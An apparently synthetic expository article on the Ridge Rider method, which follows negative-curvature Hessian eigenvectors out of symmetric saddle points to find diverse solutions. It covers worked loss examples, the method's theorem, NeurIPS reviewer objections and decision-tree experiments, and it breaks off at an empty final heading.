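# Finding different solutions by following negative-curvature Hessian directions out of symmetric saddle points

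## Saddle points, symmetry and why gradient descent keeps finding the same solution

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It starts with initial parameters, usually small random numbers, and changes them step by step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Most problems have many parameter settings with equally low error, and the resulting networks can behave differently. For example, an image classifier can get its training pictures right by relying on shape or on texture. Relying on shape tends to work better on new kinds of pictures, but texture is easier to learn, and gradient descent usually finds a network that relies on it.

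*Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to search deliberately for the solutions that gradient descent tends to miss. The method starts at a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. It sends copies of the model along different downhill directions and branches again where a path ends. The need for this method comes from how ordinary gradient descent behaves near a saddle.

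### Slope and curvature with two parameters

A loss is a function that assigns one number, the error, to every setting of the parameters. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, use this one, with two parameters x and y:

L(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y²

The gradient is the list of slopes, one per parameter, which here is (x, y³ − y). It points uphill, so gradient descent multiplies it by a small number α, the step size, and subtracts the result from the parameters. At (2, 2) the gradient is (2, 6), and a step with α = 0.1 leads to (1.8, 1.4). The gradient is zero only at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

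The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change as the parameters move. For this loss it has 1 in the top left corner, 3y² − 1 in the bottom right, and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. Its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which equals the curvature of the loss in that direction. At (0, 0) the eigenvectors are the two axes, with curvature 1 along x and −1 along y, so the loss rises along x and falls along y. A point of zero gradient with this property is a saddle point. Its index is the number of independent directions of negative curvature, which is 1 here. At (0, 1) and (0, −1) the curvatures are 1 and 2, so the index is 0 and both points are minima. Lee and colleagues use the term "strict saddle" for a point of zero gradient whose Hessian has at least one strictly negative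 eigenvalue.

For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes computing it exactly as prohibitively difficult for full-scale architectures. But the Hessian-vector product, which is the Hessian multiplied by a chosen vector v, takes little compute. With v = (3, 2) in the example, multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of v and adding gives 3x + 2(y³ − y). Differentiating this gives (3, 6y² − 2), which at the origin is (3, −2), the same as the full matrix times v. Software that computes gradients can do this without storing the matrix.

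### How gradient descent leaves a saddle

Very close to a saddle, the gradient is approximately the Hessian times the displacement from the saddle. Split that displacement into components a₁, a₂ and so on, one along each eigenvector, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. A step of gradient descent subtracts αλᵢaᵢ from component i, so it multiplies the component by (1 − αλᵢ). After T steps:

aᵢ(T) = (1 − αλᵢ)ᵀ · aᵢ(0), where the raised T is the number of steps

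Parker-Holder and colleagues derive the same rule in an appendix, as a well-known fact, but their last line omits the starting component aᵢ(0). When the curvature is positive, the factor is below 1 (for a small enough α) and the component shrinks toward zero. Negative curvature makes the component grow, and the more negative it is, the faster the growth. Lee and colleagues note that this resembles power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's dominant eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix.

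Suppose a saddle has two downhill directions with curvatures −4 and −1, and the step size α is 0.1. Each step multiplies the displacement along these directions by 1.4 and 1.1, which compounds to about 837 and 6.7 over 20 steps. A run that starts with a displacement of 0.0001 in each direction is then about 0.084 along the steep direction and 0.0007 along the gentle one, a ratio of 124 to 1. Its displacement started halfway between the two eigenvectors and is now within half a degree of the steeper one.

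This matters for where the run ends up. The following loss has exactly those curvatures at the origin:

L(x, y) = x⁴ − 2x² + y⁴/16 − ½y² + x²y²

It has four equally good minima, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), each with a loss of −1. A run from (0.0001, 0.0001) ends at (1, 0). For it to reach (0, 2) instead, y would first have to grow to around 1. That takes about 97 steps at a factor of 1.1 per step, over which the factor of 1.4 for x compounds to roughly 10¹⁴. The run therefore reaches (0, 2) only if x starts out smaller than roughly 10⁻¹⁴. Restarting from random points near the saddle almost always leads to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Starting closer to the saddle makes this worse, because x, the steep direction, then outgrows y over more steps.

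This argument covers only runs that pass near the saddle. Gradient descent on the same loss reaches (0, 2) when it starts from (0.1, 1.5), well away from the origin. Even near the saddle, the exit direction doesn't fully determine the solution, because the loss further out can bend the path. But the case is common in practice, since small random weights put a network near such a point.

Getting stuck at a saddle is a separate problem that is mostly solved. In the first example above, the only starts that end at the saddle lie exactly on the x-axis. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, with a random start and a small enough step size, gradient descent converges to a given strict saddle with probability zero. Noise speeds up the escape. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) proves that one small random perturbation, followed by a fixed number of gradient steps, lowers the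 loss by a set amount with high probability. This result doesn't establish where the run goes, because a perturbation only draws new starting components aᵢ(0), and after that the same factors apply.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also plot this effect for a small decision problem. Two gradient descent runs from the same saddle trace the same path, while two paths that follow different eigenvectors separate and reach distinct solutions. This is weak evidence against gradient descent, because two deterministic runs from the same start could not have differed, and the arithmetic above is a better argument. *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games* (Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues, 2022) reports a related pattern in games between several learners, where existing methods often find solutions in small subspaces even after many random restarts.

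### What a symmetry does to the gradient

A symmetry of a loss is a transformation of the parameters that never changes the loss. The usual example in a neural network is swapping two hidden units, incoming and outgoing weights together: the network computes the same thing as before. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, illustrate the swap with two parameters:

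L(w₁, w₂) = log(½((w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)²) + 1)

Exchanging w₁ and w₂ doesn't change the loss. It swaps the minima, (1, 2) and (2, 1), and leaves every point on the line w₁ = w₂ fixed.

At a point on that line, moving in the direction (1, −1) makes the two parameters unequal. Exchanging the parameters turns this direction into (−1, 1) without changing the loss, so the loss has the same slope in both directions. Slopes in opposite directions are also negatives of each other, so both must be zero. Yang and Ziyin (2025) prove more generally, in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, that at a point a symmetry leaves unchanged, it also leaves the gradient unchanged. For a reflection such as this exchange, the gradient therefore has no component that breaks the symmetry. They also show that the Hessian at such a point separates into blocks, so curvature never mixes the directions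 that preserve the symmetry with those that break it.

The gradient can be nonzero on the line of symmetry, w₁ = w₂. In the example, it is (−0.4, −0.4) at (0, 0). Along the line, where w₁ = w₂ = w, both entries are proportional to w³ − 3, so the gradient is zero only at w ≈ 1.44. That point is a saddle, because the curvature is about 6.2 along the line and −0.08 across it.

Gradient descent that starts exactly on the line cannot leave it, since no slope points off it. Şimşek and colleagues prove this for the limit of infinitely small steps, and also that a path starting outside all such symmetric subspaces never enters one in finite time, though it may approach one forever. So a run from (0, 0) moves along the line and settles at the saddle. A run that starts slightly to one side leaves slowly. With α = 0.1 and a curvature of −0.08, the gap between the two parameters takes about 88 steps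 to double. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning (2023)* derives the same multiplicative rule for the symmetry-breaking component near symmetric subspaces in general, assuming the other parameters move slowly. The amplification described in the previous section can therefore begin before the whole gradient vanishes.

This is why a symmetric starting point has to be searched for. Ridge Rider starts at what Parker-Holder and colleagues call the maximally invariant saddle, which is the point with the smallest gradient among those that every symmetry leaves unchanged. Their definition needs some restriction on which symmetries count. Read literally, it admits any one-to-one transformation that preserves the loss, even one that only swaps two points of equal loss, and hardly any point is unchanged by all such transformations. The definition works for an ordinary family of symmetries,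 such as permutations of units, and the search is then easier than it might look. *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network* (2020) contains a result implying that a point where the loss restricted to the symmetric subspace has zero gradient is also a point where the full loss has zero gradient. In the example, it is therefore enough to minimise along the line.

A zero gradient does not guarantee a direction of negative curvature. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that in supervised learning, where the training data include correct answers, setting the network's weights near zero gives a starting point close to a suitable one. This works for a chain of two weights with loss ½(uv − 1)², because the Hessian eigenvalues at the origin are 1 and −1. With a third weight, the loss becomes ½(uvw − 1)² and every second derivative at the origin is zero, so there is no eigenvector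 with negative curvature to follow.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, work out how this affects training time in networks with smooth activation functions. They start the first r layers at a small scale ε and the rest at scale one. With r = 2, the time to leave the saddle grows like log(1/ε), as the compounding above would suggest. With r ≥ 3, it grows much faster, like 1/ε to the power r − 2. Starting near zero is therefore not a reliable way to get deep networks to branch.

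### Three things "different solutions" can mean

The minima (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different points but the same solution, because they differ only in which unit has which name. Minima like these, which a symmetry turns into one another, are relabelled solutions. Şimşek and colleagues count them for a network that has no more units than it needs and one zero-loss solution up to relabelling. A single hidden layer of four units gives 24 copies, and three such layers give 13,824, all computing the same function. A method that returned a thousand of these copies would have found only one distinct solution. Relabelling does matter when separately trained players have to match each other, because two players who pick different conventions will fail together even if the conventions are equally good.

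More often, people who ask for diverse solutions want different behaviour, meaning networks that give different outputs for some inputs or policies that act differently in some situations. Examples are the shape and texture classifiers, and two policies that earn the same reward although only one still works after a disturbance.

The distance between two networks' parameters is not a reliable measure of how differently they behave. Şimşek and colleagues show that one extra unit per layer is enough to join all those relabelled minima into a single connected set on which the network computes the same function. Curvature can rule out some relabellings, because permutations and sign flips preserve the Hessian's eigenvalues. In the four-minimum loss above, the eigenvalues are 8 and 1 at (1, 0) but 4 and 2 at (0, 2), so no permutation or sign flip maps one minimum to the other. But two networks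 that no relabelling connects may still compute the same function, so the direct test is to compare their outputs, preferably on inputs unlike the training data.

Two runs can also learn the same things in a different order. When Parker-Holder and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits, the choice of first eigenvector changed which digits the network learned first. It learned 0 and 1 first along eigenvectors with the most negative curvature, and 8 first along those with much weaker negative curvature. This leaves open whether the finished classifiers differ.

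Branching guarantees only that the copies start in different directions. This is enough to find a different solution on the four-minimum loss, where a copy that follows the gentle direction reaches (0, 2), which gradient descent from the same neighbourhood almost never reaches. On Şimşek and colleagues' loss, the saddle has a single downhill direction, and following it both ways leads to (1, 2) and (2, 1), which are the same solution with the labels swapped. On a real training problem, the eigenvalues alone are not enough to determine which of these cases applies. Each trial of the method therefore needs a check of whether its branches ended in relabelled copies, different behaviour, or the same behaviour learned in a different order.

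## How Ridge Rider branches and follows a direction

Ridge Rider gives each copy of the model one Hessian eigenvector with negative curvature, and the copy keeps following it even where another direction is steeper. The exact version of the method computes the full Hessian and all its eigenvectors after every step, which restricts it to problems with few parameters. But this version is the simplest to explain, and the main theorem is about it.

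### Finding the symmetric start

Parker-Holder and colleagues define the symmetric start as a constrained minimum:

θ_start = arg min |∇J(θ)|, subject to φ(θ) = θ for every symmetry φ

Training optimizes J, such as a loss or an expected reward, and |∇J| is the length of its gradient. For the two-parameter loss with minima (1, 2) and (2, 1), |∇J| is zero at the saddle w₁ = w₂ ≈ 1.44.

Solving this directly requires a list of the symmetries, which the user may not have. For tabular decision problems, where the policy has separate parameters for each state, Parker-Holder and colleagues minimise something that doesn't mention symmetries at all:

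|∇J(θ)| − λH(π), with λ > 0

H is the entropy of the policy π, a measure of randomness. It is highest when all actions are equally likely, so a policy with maximum entropy cannot favour one of two interchangeable actions. According to an appendix, among policies with the same gradient length, the one with the highest total entropy is unchanged by every symmetry. If two interchangeable states had different entropies, copying the parameters of the higher-entropy state to the other would raise the total. The appendix gives no derivation for its claim that this copying preserves the gradient length.

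The starting point depends heavily on the weight λ. Suppose a policy makes a single decision between a reward of 10 and a reward of −1, choosing the 10 with probability p. Under the usual softmax parametrisation, which turns one number per action into probabilities, the gradient has length 15.6 · p(1 − p). This is largest at p = ½ and approaches zero as the policy becomes certain of either action. With λ = 1, the objective is lowest when the probability of either action is about 2 in ten million, so the "symmetric" start is almost committed to the other action. The minimum is at p = ½ only when λ is above about 7.8.

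Even then, the gradient at p = ½ has length 3.9, so the start isn't a saddle. The Hessian there is also zero, so there is no ridge to follow. Problems with several decisions in a row do have curvature at the uniform policy, because the probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of the decisions leading to it. But the gradient there can still be far from zero. The method needs a start only "at or near" a strict saddle, but the entropy objective doesn't guarantee one.

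A problem can also have several stationary points (points of zero gradient), and it isn't obvious which to use. Lorraine and colleagues describe this choice as a problem Ridge Rider left open, and suggest preferring the point whose negative eigenvalues have the largest total size. On the four-minimum loss from the previous section, x⁴ − 2x² + y⁴/16 − ½y² + x²y², that total is 5 at the origin and 1.18 at another stationary point near (0.58, 1.15), which has only one negative eigenvalue. The rule selects the origin, which is also the only point that both reflections (x to −x and y to −y) leave in place.

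### Following one eigenvector

From the start, the method lists the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, or only the N most negative ones if there are too many. Each eigenvector gives two copies, because at a saddle the loss falls in both directions along it. A copy then repeats three operations:

1. It steps from θ to θ − αe, where e is its eigenvector, scaled to length 1.
2. It recomputes the Hessian at the new point and takes the eigenvector with the greatest overlap with the old one. Overlap here means the inner product, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them.
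3. It checks whether to stop.

Gradient descent starts slowly near a saddle because the gradient is tiny there, but a copy following a ridge takes steps of length α however flat the loss is. An eigenvector and its negative are equally valid, and numerical software may return either, so the copy has to choose the sign of e that points the same way as before. Otherwise it will step back to where it came from.

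The following values come from the four-minimum loss, for the copy that leaves the origin along y, the gentler direction, with α = 0.1:

| Position on the y-axis | Loss | Curvature along y | Curvature along x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| 1.0 | −0.44 | −0.25 | −2 |
| 1.2 | −0.59 | 0.08 | −1.12 |
| 1.5 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 | −0.87 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

After 20 steps the copy is at (0, 2), the minimum that gradient descent tends to miss. The 21st step would raise the loss, so the ride ends. In this example the eigenvectors on the y-axis never rotate, so a copy that kept stepping in its original direction would do just as well. Recomputing the eigenvectors matters on losses where they rotate.

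Parker-Holder and colleagues leave the stopping rule open as a heuristic that may depend on the curvature, the loss or something else. In their decision-tree experiments, a ride ends when the policy stops improving or when the overlap between consecutive eigenvectors falls below 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. Before ending a ride for low overlap, the algorithm halves the step size repeatedly to check whether a shorter step keeps the overlap above the threshold.

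This choice can change where the search branches. In the example above, if the ride stopped when the curvature along the ridge was no longer negative, it would end at y = 1.2. The curvature along x is still −1.12 there, so the method would branch again instead of continuing to (0, 2).

### Branching again, and naming what comes out

When a ride ends, the method recomputes the eigenvectors at that point and branches again if any curvature is negative. If none is, ordinary gradient descent can finish the optimization. Unlike a saddle point, the end of a ride usually has a nonzero gradient, so one of the two directions along an eigenvector generally leads uphill at first.

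Ridge Rider keeps the copies it has not yet processed in an archive. It can take the oldest first, which is breadth-first search and explores every first choice before any second choice, or the newest first, which is depth-first search and follows one chain of choices to its end before going back. Parker-Holder and colleagues also mention picking at random or ranking the archive by current loss. The order matters because the tree grows fast: following six eigenvectors in both directions gives 12 copies after the first branching, 144 after the second and 1,728 after the third.

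Each solution gets a fingerprint, the list of eigenvector ranks chosen at successive branching points. Rank 0 is the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue at that point, and rank 1 is the next. A fingerprint of [2, 0] means the copy took the third most negative direction at its first branching point and the most negative one at its second. Separately trained players can use fingerprints to settle on compatible policies without exchanging parameters.

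A fingerprint can match more than one solution, because it doesn't record which of the two directions a copy took. Parker-Holder and colleagues write in the main text that a fingerprint determines a solution uniquely except where eigenvalues repeat, but their pseudocode for coordination includes a comment that several solutions can share a fingerprint because of the missing direction. On the four-minimum loss, [0] covers both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and [1] covers both (0, 2) and (0, −2). That does no harm here, since the two solutions in each pair differ only by relabelling, but in general the two directions may lead to different behaviour.

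### Earlier methods that used eigenvectors or search trees

Methods that step along Hessian eigenvectors predate Ridge Rider. *Eigen Vector Descent and Line Search for Multilayer Perceptron* (Satoh and Nakano, 2012) used such steps to get small networks out of "crevasses", long and nearly flat valleys with extremely steep walls. Gradient descent tends to bounce between the walls, while one of the eigenvectors usually points along the valley floor. Each cycle computes all the eigenvectors, estimates the best step length along each, and moves one network. Variants take the single best eigenvector step, a combination of steps along all the eigenvectors, or the better of the two.

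On artificial data from a polynomial, the best variant recovered the correct weights in 80 of 100 runs from random starts, while standard methods never did. The problem had only one correct answer, however. Satoh and Nakano keep no archive, and their network can change eigenvectors at every cycle, which is why Parker-Holder and colleagues describe the method as a short-sighted version of their own. A Ridge Rider copy stays on its eigenvector even when another would give a larger immediate gain.

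Starting from a saddle on purpose also has a precedent, which Parker-Holder and colleagues don't mention. Nakano, Satoh and Ohwaki train a network with one fewer hidden unit than they want and use its optimum to construct a line of saddles for the larger network. Descending from that line always gives a better solution than the smaller network's. They again aimed for a lower error, not a range of solutions.

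For Ridge Rider's tree, Parker-Holder and colleagues cite branch and bound, a 1960 method for problems with discrete choices. Branch and bound splits the possible solutions into groups and computes a limit on how good any solution in each group could be. It discards a group when that limit is worse than the best solution already found. Ridge Rider also branches, but it doesn't compute a limit on how low the loss could get further down a branch, so skipping a branch always risks missing a better solution.

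### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The main theoretical result concerns two consecutive steps, from θ to θ′ = θ − αe(θ) and then to θ″ = θ′ − αe(θ′). It has two conditions:

- **Alignment:** ⟨∇L(θ), e(θ)⟩ ≥ γ‖∇L(θ)‖ for some γ between 0 and 1. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the eigenvector is therefore at least γ.
- **Step size:** α ≤ Δγ²/(16β). Here Δ is the eigengap, the distance from the followed eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour, and β limits how fast the Hessian changes as the parameters move.

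If both hold, then L(θ″) ≤ L(θ) − γα‖∇L(θ)‖, so the loss falls by at least a known amount.

The step size limit depends on the eigengap Δ because the second step uses a new eigenvector. A lemma in the appendix shows that a step of length α changes the eigenvector by at most √(4βα/Δ). With the largest step the theorem allows, this bound equals γ/2. The new eigenvector can therefore lose at most half of the guaranteed alignment, so the second step still goes downhill. The permitted step shrinks quickly as γ or the eigengap decreases. With β = 1, γ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, α can be at most 0.0016, and halving γ divides that limit by four.

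The statement in the main text defines β as a limit on the size of the Hessian, while the appendix defines it as a limit on the Hessian's rate of change. The proof needs the appendix's definition, since a large Hessian that never changes has eigenvectors that never turn.

The proof also assumes that the curvature along the ridge is not positive. The theorem doesn't list this condition, but it is false without it. One counterexample is L(x, y) = ½x², starting at x = 0.01 with α = 0.06. With γ = 0.99, β = 1 and an eigengap of 1, both stated conditions hold, but two steps carry the copy past the minimum to x = −0.11, and the loss rises more than a hundredfold.

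For a whole ride that starts at a saddle, Parker-Holder and colleagues add up the steps. To a first approximation the gradient after T steps is

∇L(θ_T) ≈ −α Σ λ(θ_t) e(θ_t), summed over the earlier steps t

The paper prints this without the minus sign, which contradicts the direction of its own steps. If every λ in the sum is negative and the current eigenvector has positive overlap with all the earlier ones, each term makes the alignment more positive. The loss then falls at every step, provided α is small.

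*Goodhart's law, diversity and a series of seemingly unrelated toy problems* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2020), a blog post about the method, simplifies this to a guarantee that holds whenever the new and old eigenvectors have positive overlap. That is too strong, because five turns of 18 degrees each pass the 0.95 threshold but together can leave the copy following a direction at a right angle to its original one.

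The theorem covers only the loss along a single path, so two copies could satisfy its conditions at every step and still reach the same minimum. It also doesn't guarantee that a ride reaches a minimum, only that the loss decreases while the conditions hold.

### When two eigenvalues cross

In the table above, x has the more negative curvature at the origin and still has the lower curvature at y = 1.5. The two eigenvalues are equal at y ≈ 1.55, where both are 0.8, and by y = 1.6 their order has reversed.

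A copy that always followed the eigenvector with the second-lowest eigenvalue would turn 90 degrees here and follow x. Choosing by overlap avoids this, because the eigenvector nearest to the old one is still y. Parker-Holder and colleagues therefore let a ridge keep its original number even after its eigenvalue changes rank. A fingerprint records the rank at branching, which may differ from the rank at the end of the ride.

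At the crossing, the eigengap is zero, so Theorem 1 permits no step. Every direction in the plane is an eigenvector, and software may return any perpendicular pair. If a copy lands exactly there, both vectors in the pair could fail the 0.95 test. The main text describes eigenvectors as continuous functions of the Hessian, but the lemma in the appendix proves this only where the eigengap is positive.

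Exact crossings like this one depend on symmetry. On the y-axis, symmetry under the reflection x → −x stops the curvature from mixing the two directions. Without such a symmetry, an exact crossing requires two separate conditions to hold at the same point on the path, which usually doesn't happen. Instead, the eigenvalues approach each other and then move apart, and their eigenvectors swap directions in between.

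Suppose that in the plane of two such eigenvectors the Hessian is a constant multiple of the identity plus this matrix:

| | |
|---|---|
| s | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | −s |

As the copy moves, s rises from −1 to 1, and the eigenvalues never get closer than 0.02. The copy's final direction depends on its step size. If one step takes s from −0.1 to 0.1, the copy skips the region where the eigenvalues are closest and keeps its direction, with an overlap of 0.995 between the directions before and after the step. If each step changes s by only 0.001, the overlap between successive directions never falls below 0.998, but the small turns add up and the copy ends up moving almost at a right angle to its original direction.

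The step-halving rule is meant to keep a copy on its ridge, but it may fail near a small eigengap. Shorter steps keep the eigenvector continuous, but the eigenvector itself may turn away from its original direction. A copy that started along a gentle direction can then drift into a steep one without failing any test.

### What the NeurIPS reviewers objected to

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper by Parker-Holder and colleagues, published four reviews of it, which range from very favourable to doubtful. The meta-reviewer, who summed up the discussion for the conference, praised the paper's novelty but criticised its lack of mathematical rigour, especially about diversity, and noted that it had no strong advocate.

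One reviewer tried to prove or disprove that the method finds diverse solutions, but could do neither. The reviewer then ran it on random cubic polynomials in two variables and found that the paths sometimes separated and sometimes converged. The cases where they converged rule out a general guarantee of diversity, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary training problems, because a cubic cannot have two isolated minima. If it did, then along the straight line joining them it would be a cubic in one variable with two minima, which is impossible. Any two paths that settled in an isolated minimum therefore had to settle in the same one. A fairer test would use losses with several minima, such as the four-minimum example, where the paths do separate.

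Parker-Holder and colleagues give a reasonable argument, though not a proof, that their method should find diverse solutions. Their copies leave the saddle in perpendicular directions and have to keep following them, which removes gradient descent's preference for the steepest exit. The researchers write that this "hopefully" leads the copies to different minima. The argument is convincing for the first part of each path, but further out, the shape of the loss can still bring the paths together.

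A related objection is that following eigenvectors may be unnecessary. The reviewer who tested cubics suggested picking random directions and reversing any that lead uphill, since several distinct starts might be enough to produce diverse solutions. Another reviewer suggested removing the steepest directions from the gradient and descending in what remains, instead of following one eigenvector. This method needs only the few most negative eigenvectors, and on the four-minimum loss, removing x from the gradient would lead to (0, 2). The published paper compares Ridge Rider with random directions on decision trees and handwritten digits, but doesn't compare it with removing the steepest directions.

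The alignment condition in Theorem 1 applies only to the one eigenvector that a copy is following. Parker-Holder and colleagues' second reviewer criticized the condition, reading it as requiring every eigenvector to stay aligned with the gradient, which would be unrealistic with millions of parameters. Just after a saddle, the alignment is nearly perfect because the first step creates a gradient along the followed eigenvector. The reviewer is right that nothing keeps the two aligned after that, but a copy can at least measure the alignment as it goes, since it has both the gradient and the eigenvector, and stop when the alignment becomes poor.

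The same reviewer considered the method prohibitively slow because it finds all the eigenvectors at every step, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. This is correct for exact Ridge Rider, and is why an approximate algorithm was used on digits.

Another reviewer pointed out that an illustration in the paper starts at a local maximum, although the method is meant to start at a saddle. This is mostly a matter of wording, since the definition of a strict saddle also covers maxima, such as the origin of the four-minimum loss. The reviewer's larger point was that following eigenvectors doesn't necessarily lead to a solution, and Theorem 1 doesn't resolve this.

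How often the branches lead to new solutions, and whether random directions would do as well with less computation, both depend on the shape of the loss far from the starting saddle. More theory of the same kind wouldn't answer these questions, which require tests on problems whose solutions we can list in advance, so we can count how many each method finds.

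## Decision trees: counting the rewarded leaves found

Solutions can be counted in a decision tree because each one is a leaf with a positive reward. Parker-Holder and colleagues generated random binary trees in which an agent starts at the top, goes left or right at each decision, and receives a reward of either 10 or −1 at the leaf it reaches. The policy has one parameter per decision. The expected reward can be computed without sampling, by multiplying each leaf's reward by the probability of reaching it and adding the results. All leaves with a reward of 10 are equally good, so the test measures how many of them a method finds.

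### A tree small enough to work by hand

Take a tree with three decisions. Decision 1 leads left to decision 2 and right to decision 3, and the four leaves pay 10, −1, −1 and 10 from left to right. Each decision has a logit θ, and the agent turns left there with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is

J = p₁(11p₂ − 1) + (1 − p₁)(10 − 11p₃)

The policy with maximum entropy has all three logits at zero, so every turn is a fair coin toss and J = 4.5. The gradient there is (0, 1.375, −1.375). Its first entry is zero because both halves of the tree are worth 4.5, and the other two favour turning towards the 10 at decisions 2 and 3. The Hessian of J is

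| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| 0.6875 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6875 | 0 | 0 |

with eigenvalues 0.972, 0 and −0.972. The loss is −J, so a direction of negative curvature for the loss is one of positive curvature for J. There is only one, (0.71, 0.5, 0.5). Moving along it raises all three logits, which sends the agent left and then left again, to the first 10. Moving the opposite way sends it right and right again, to the other 10.

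Plain gradient ascent on J finds neither. It raises θ₂ and lowers θ₃ by equal amounts, so the two halves stay equally valuable and θ₁ never moves. The run converges to a policy that picks either half with equal probability, then takes the reward of 10 in that half. This policy also earns 10, so it can't be improved. A small nudge to θ₁ makes little difference. If θ₁ starts at 0.0001, it is only about 0.0013 when the expected reward reaches 9.99.

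### The start is not a saddle

The gradient at the uniform policy has length 1.94, which is not small. No finite logits bring the gradient to zero, because the slope at decision 2, 11 · p₁ · p₂(1 − p₂), is positive for all of them.

The same holds for every tree with at least one 10 and one −1. Each such tree has a decision with both rewards beneath it but no lower decision that also has both. All the leaves on one side of this decision pay 10, and all those on the other side pay −1. The size of the slope there is 11 times p(1 − p) times the probability of reaching the decision, and none of these factors is zero when the logits are finite. These trees therefore have no saddle at any finite setting of the logits, although Lorraine and colleagues give tabular reinforcement learning as a case in which Ridge Rider can find its saddle analytically, and Parker-Holder and colleagues label their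 starting point in the trees a saddle.

In the small tree the gradient is at a right angle to the ridge, so the alignment condition of Theorem 1 fails at the first step and the guarantees from the previous section don't apply there. The method can still work, because the curvature points to the two leaves even though the gradient isn't zero.

### Following the ridge, with and without symmetry

The two 10s in this tree are relabelled versions of the same solution, since mirroring the tree swaps them. Changing the last leaf from 10 to 4 tests whether the ridge depends on that symmetry. The gradient at the uniform policy becomes (0.75, 1.375, −0.625), and gradient ascent goes to the remaining 10. The Hessian still has exactly one positive eigenvalue, 0.755, and its eigenvector is (0.71, 0.64, 0.29). The table below gives the expected reward after moving a given distance in a straight line along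 the ridge.

| Distance | Both leaves pay 10, either way | One pays 4, towards the 10 | One pays 4, towards the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 6.05 | 6.28 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 8.22 | 8.72 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 9.77 | 9.90 | 3.55 |

So the ridge separates the leaves even without symmetry. However, the last column shows that the reward first drops from 3 to about 2 on the way to the leaf with reward 4. Read strictly, the rule that a ride ends when the policy stops improving would end this ride at its first step. The good leaves in the paper's trees all have a reward of 10, but the same drop can happen when one side of a tree has more of them.

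The table uses straight lines, whereas Ridge Rider recomputes the eigenvector as it goes, which is slower in the symmetric tree. With steps of 0.5, the recomputed direction after six steps is (0.19, 0.07, 0.98), almost entirely the logit of decision 3. Most of the remaining positive curvature is there, even though the agent hardly ever reaches decision 3 as it turns left more often. The expected reward after those six steps is 5.6, against 7.2 for the straight line, and it levels off at about 5.9. The overlap between successive eigenvectors stays above 0.98, so the 0.95 test never ends the ride. The copy still favours turning left, and ordinary gradient ascent from there reaches the left-hand 10.

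### The experiment on random trees

Parker-Holder and colleagues generated 20 random trees at each of the depths 4, 6, 8 and 10. Ridge Rider searched each tree breadth-first, with a budget of 100,000 iterations and at most six ridges per branching point. There were three baselines:

- gradient descent from random starting points,
- gradient descent from the uniform policy,
- random directions of length one, also from the uniform policy.

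Each baseline ran for as many steps as Ridge Rider had used on the same tree. Ridge Rider often found over 90% of the solutions. Gradient descent found at most 50% at any depth, and random directions also did poorly.

The comparison with gradient descent from the uniform policy means little, because all those runs are identical. Gradient descent from random starts is a more meaningful baseline. Even when the number of steps is equal, a step of exact Ridge Rider takes far more computation than a gradient step.

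Ridge Rider also had an advantage in step length, because it took the largest step that kept it on its ridge while the baselines used a fixed step of 0.1. An appendix reports results for two restricted versions of Ridge Rider, one with the step fixed at 0.1 and one that also stops updating the eigenvector. Each restriction lowered the share of solutions found, but even the version with both restrictions beat all three baselines, so step length alone doesn't explain the lead.

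What counts as a solution is less clear. If both leaves under a decision have reward 10, the logit of that decision has no effect on the expected reward, so the slope and curvature along it are zero everywhere and no ridge can separate the two leaves. The paper doesn't specify whether such a pair counts once or twice, which determines whether a method can reach 100%. It also doesn't specify how to score a policy that divides its probability between several leaves with reward 10, such as the one gradient ascent reaches in the small tree.

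### Fixed eigenvectors and random directions

Further tests, on trees of depth 12 with ten random seeds, compare full Ridge Rider with random directions chosen to point uphill in reward, and with eigenvectors computed once and never updated. These tests come close to the random-direction comparison that one NeurIPS reviewer of Parker-Holder and colleagues' paper had asked for.

The fixed eigenvectors were competitive with the full method, which Parker-Holder and colleagues take as clear evidence that eigenvectors matter and random directions are no substitute. That seems right for these trees. The sign of each component decides one turn, so following a random direction far enough in a straight line leads to a random leaf. Only one random direction in 64 leads to a particular leaf six decisions down. In a small tree with three decisions, flipping the sign raises the share of random directions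 that end at a 10 from a half to three quarters. But a flip adds only one more leaf to try, however many decisions the tree has. An eigenvector such as (0.71, 0.5, 0.5) coordinates the turns along a whole path.

The result for fixed eigenvectors, however, calls into question the need to recompute the Hessian after every step. If the initial directions account for most of the method's success, that computation is mostly wasted, and the same reviewer had suggested recomputing the eigenvectors only rarely. But not updating the eigenvector lowered the score on the shallower trees, and updating proved essential on handwritten digits. On the three-decision tree, updating slows the copy down, but that tree is too small to show how often this happens.

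### Getting the Hessian from sampled trajectories

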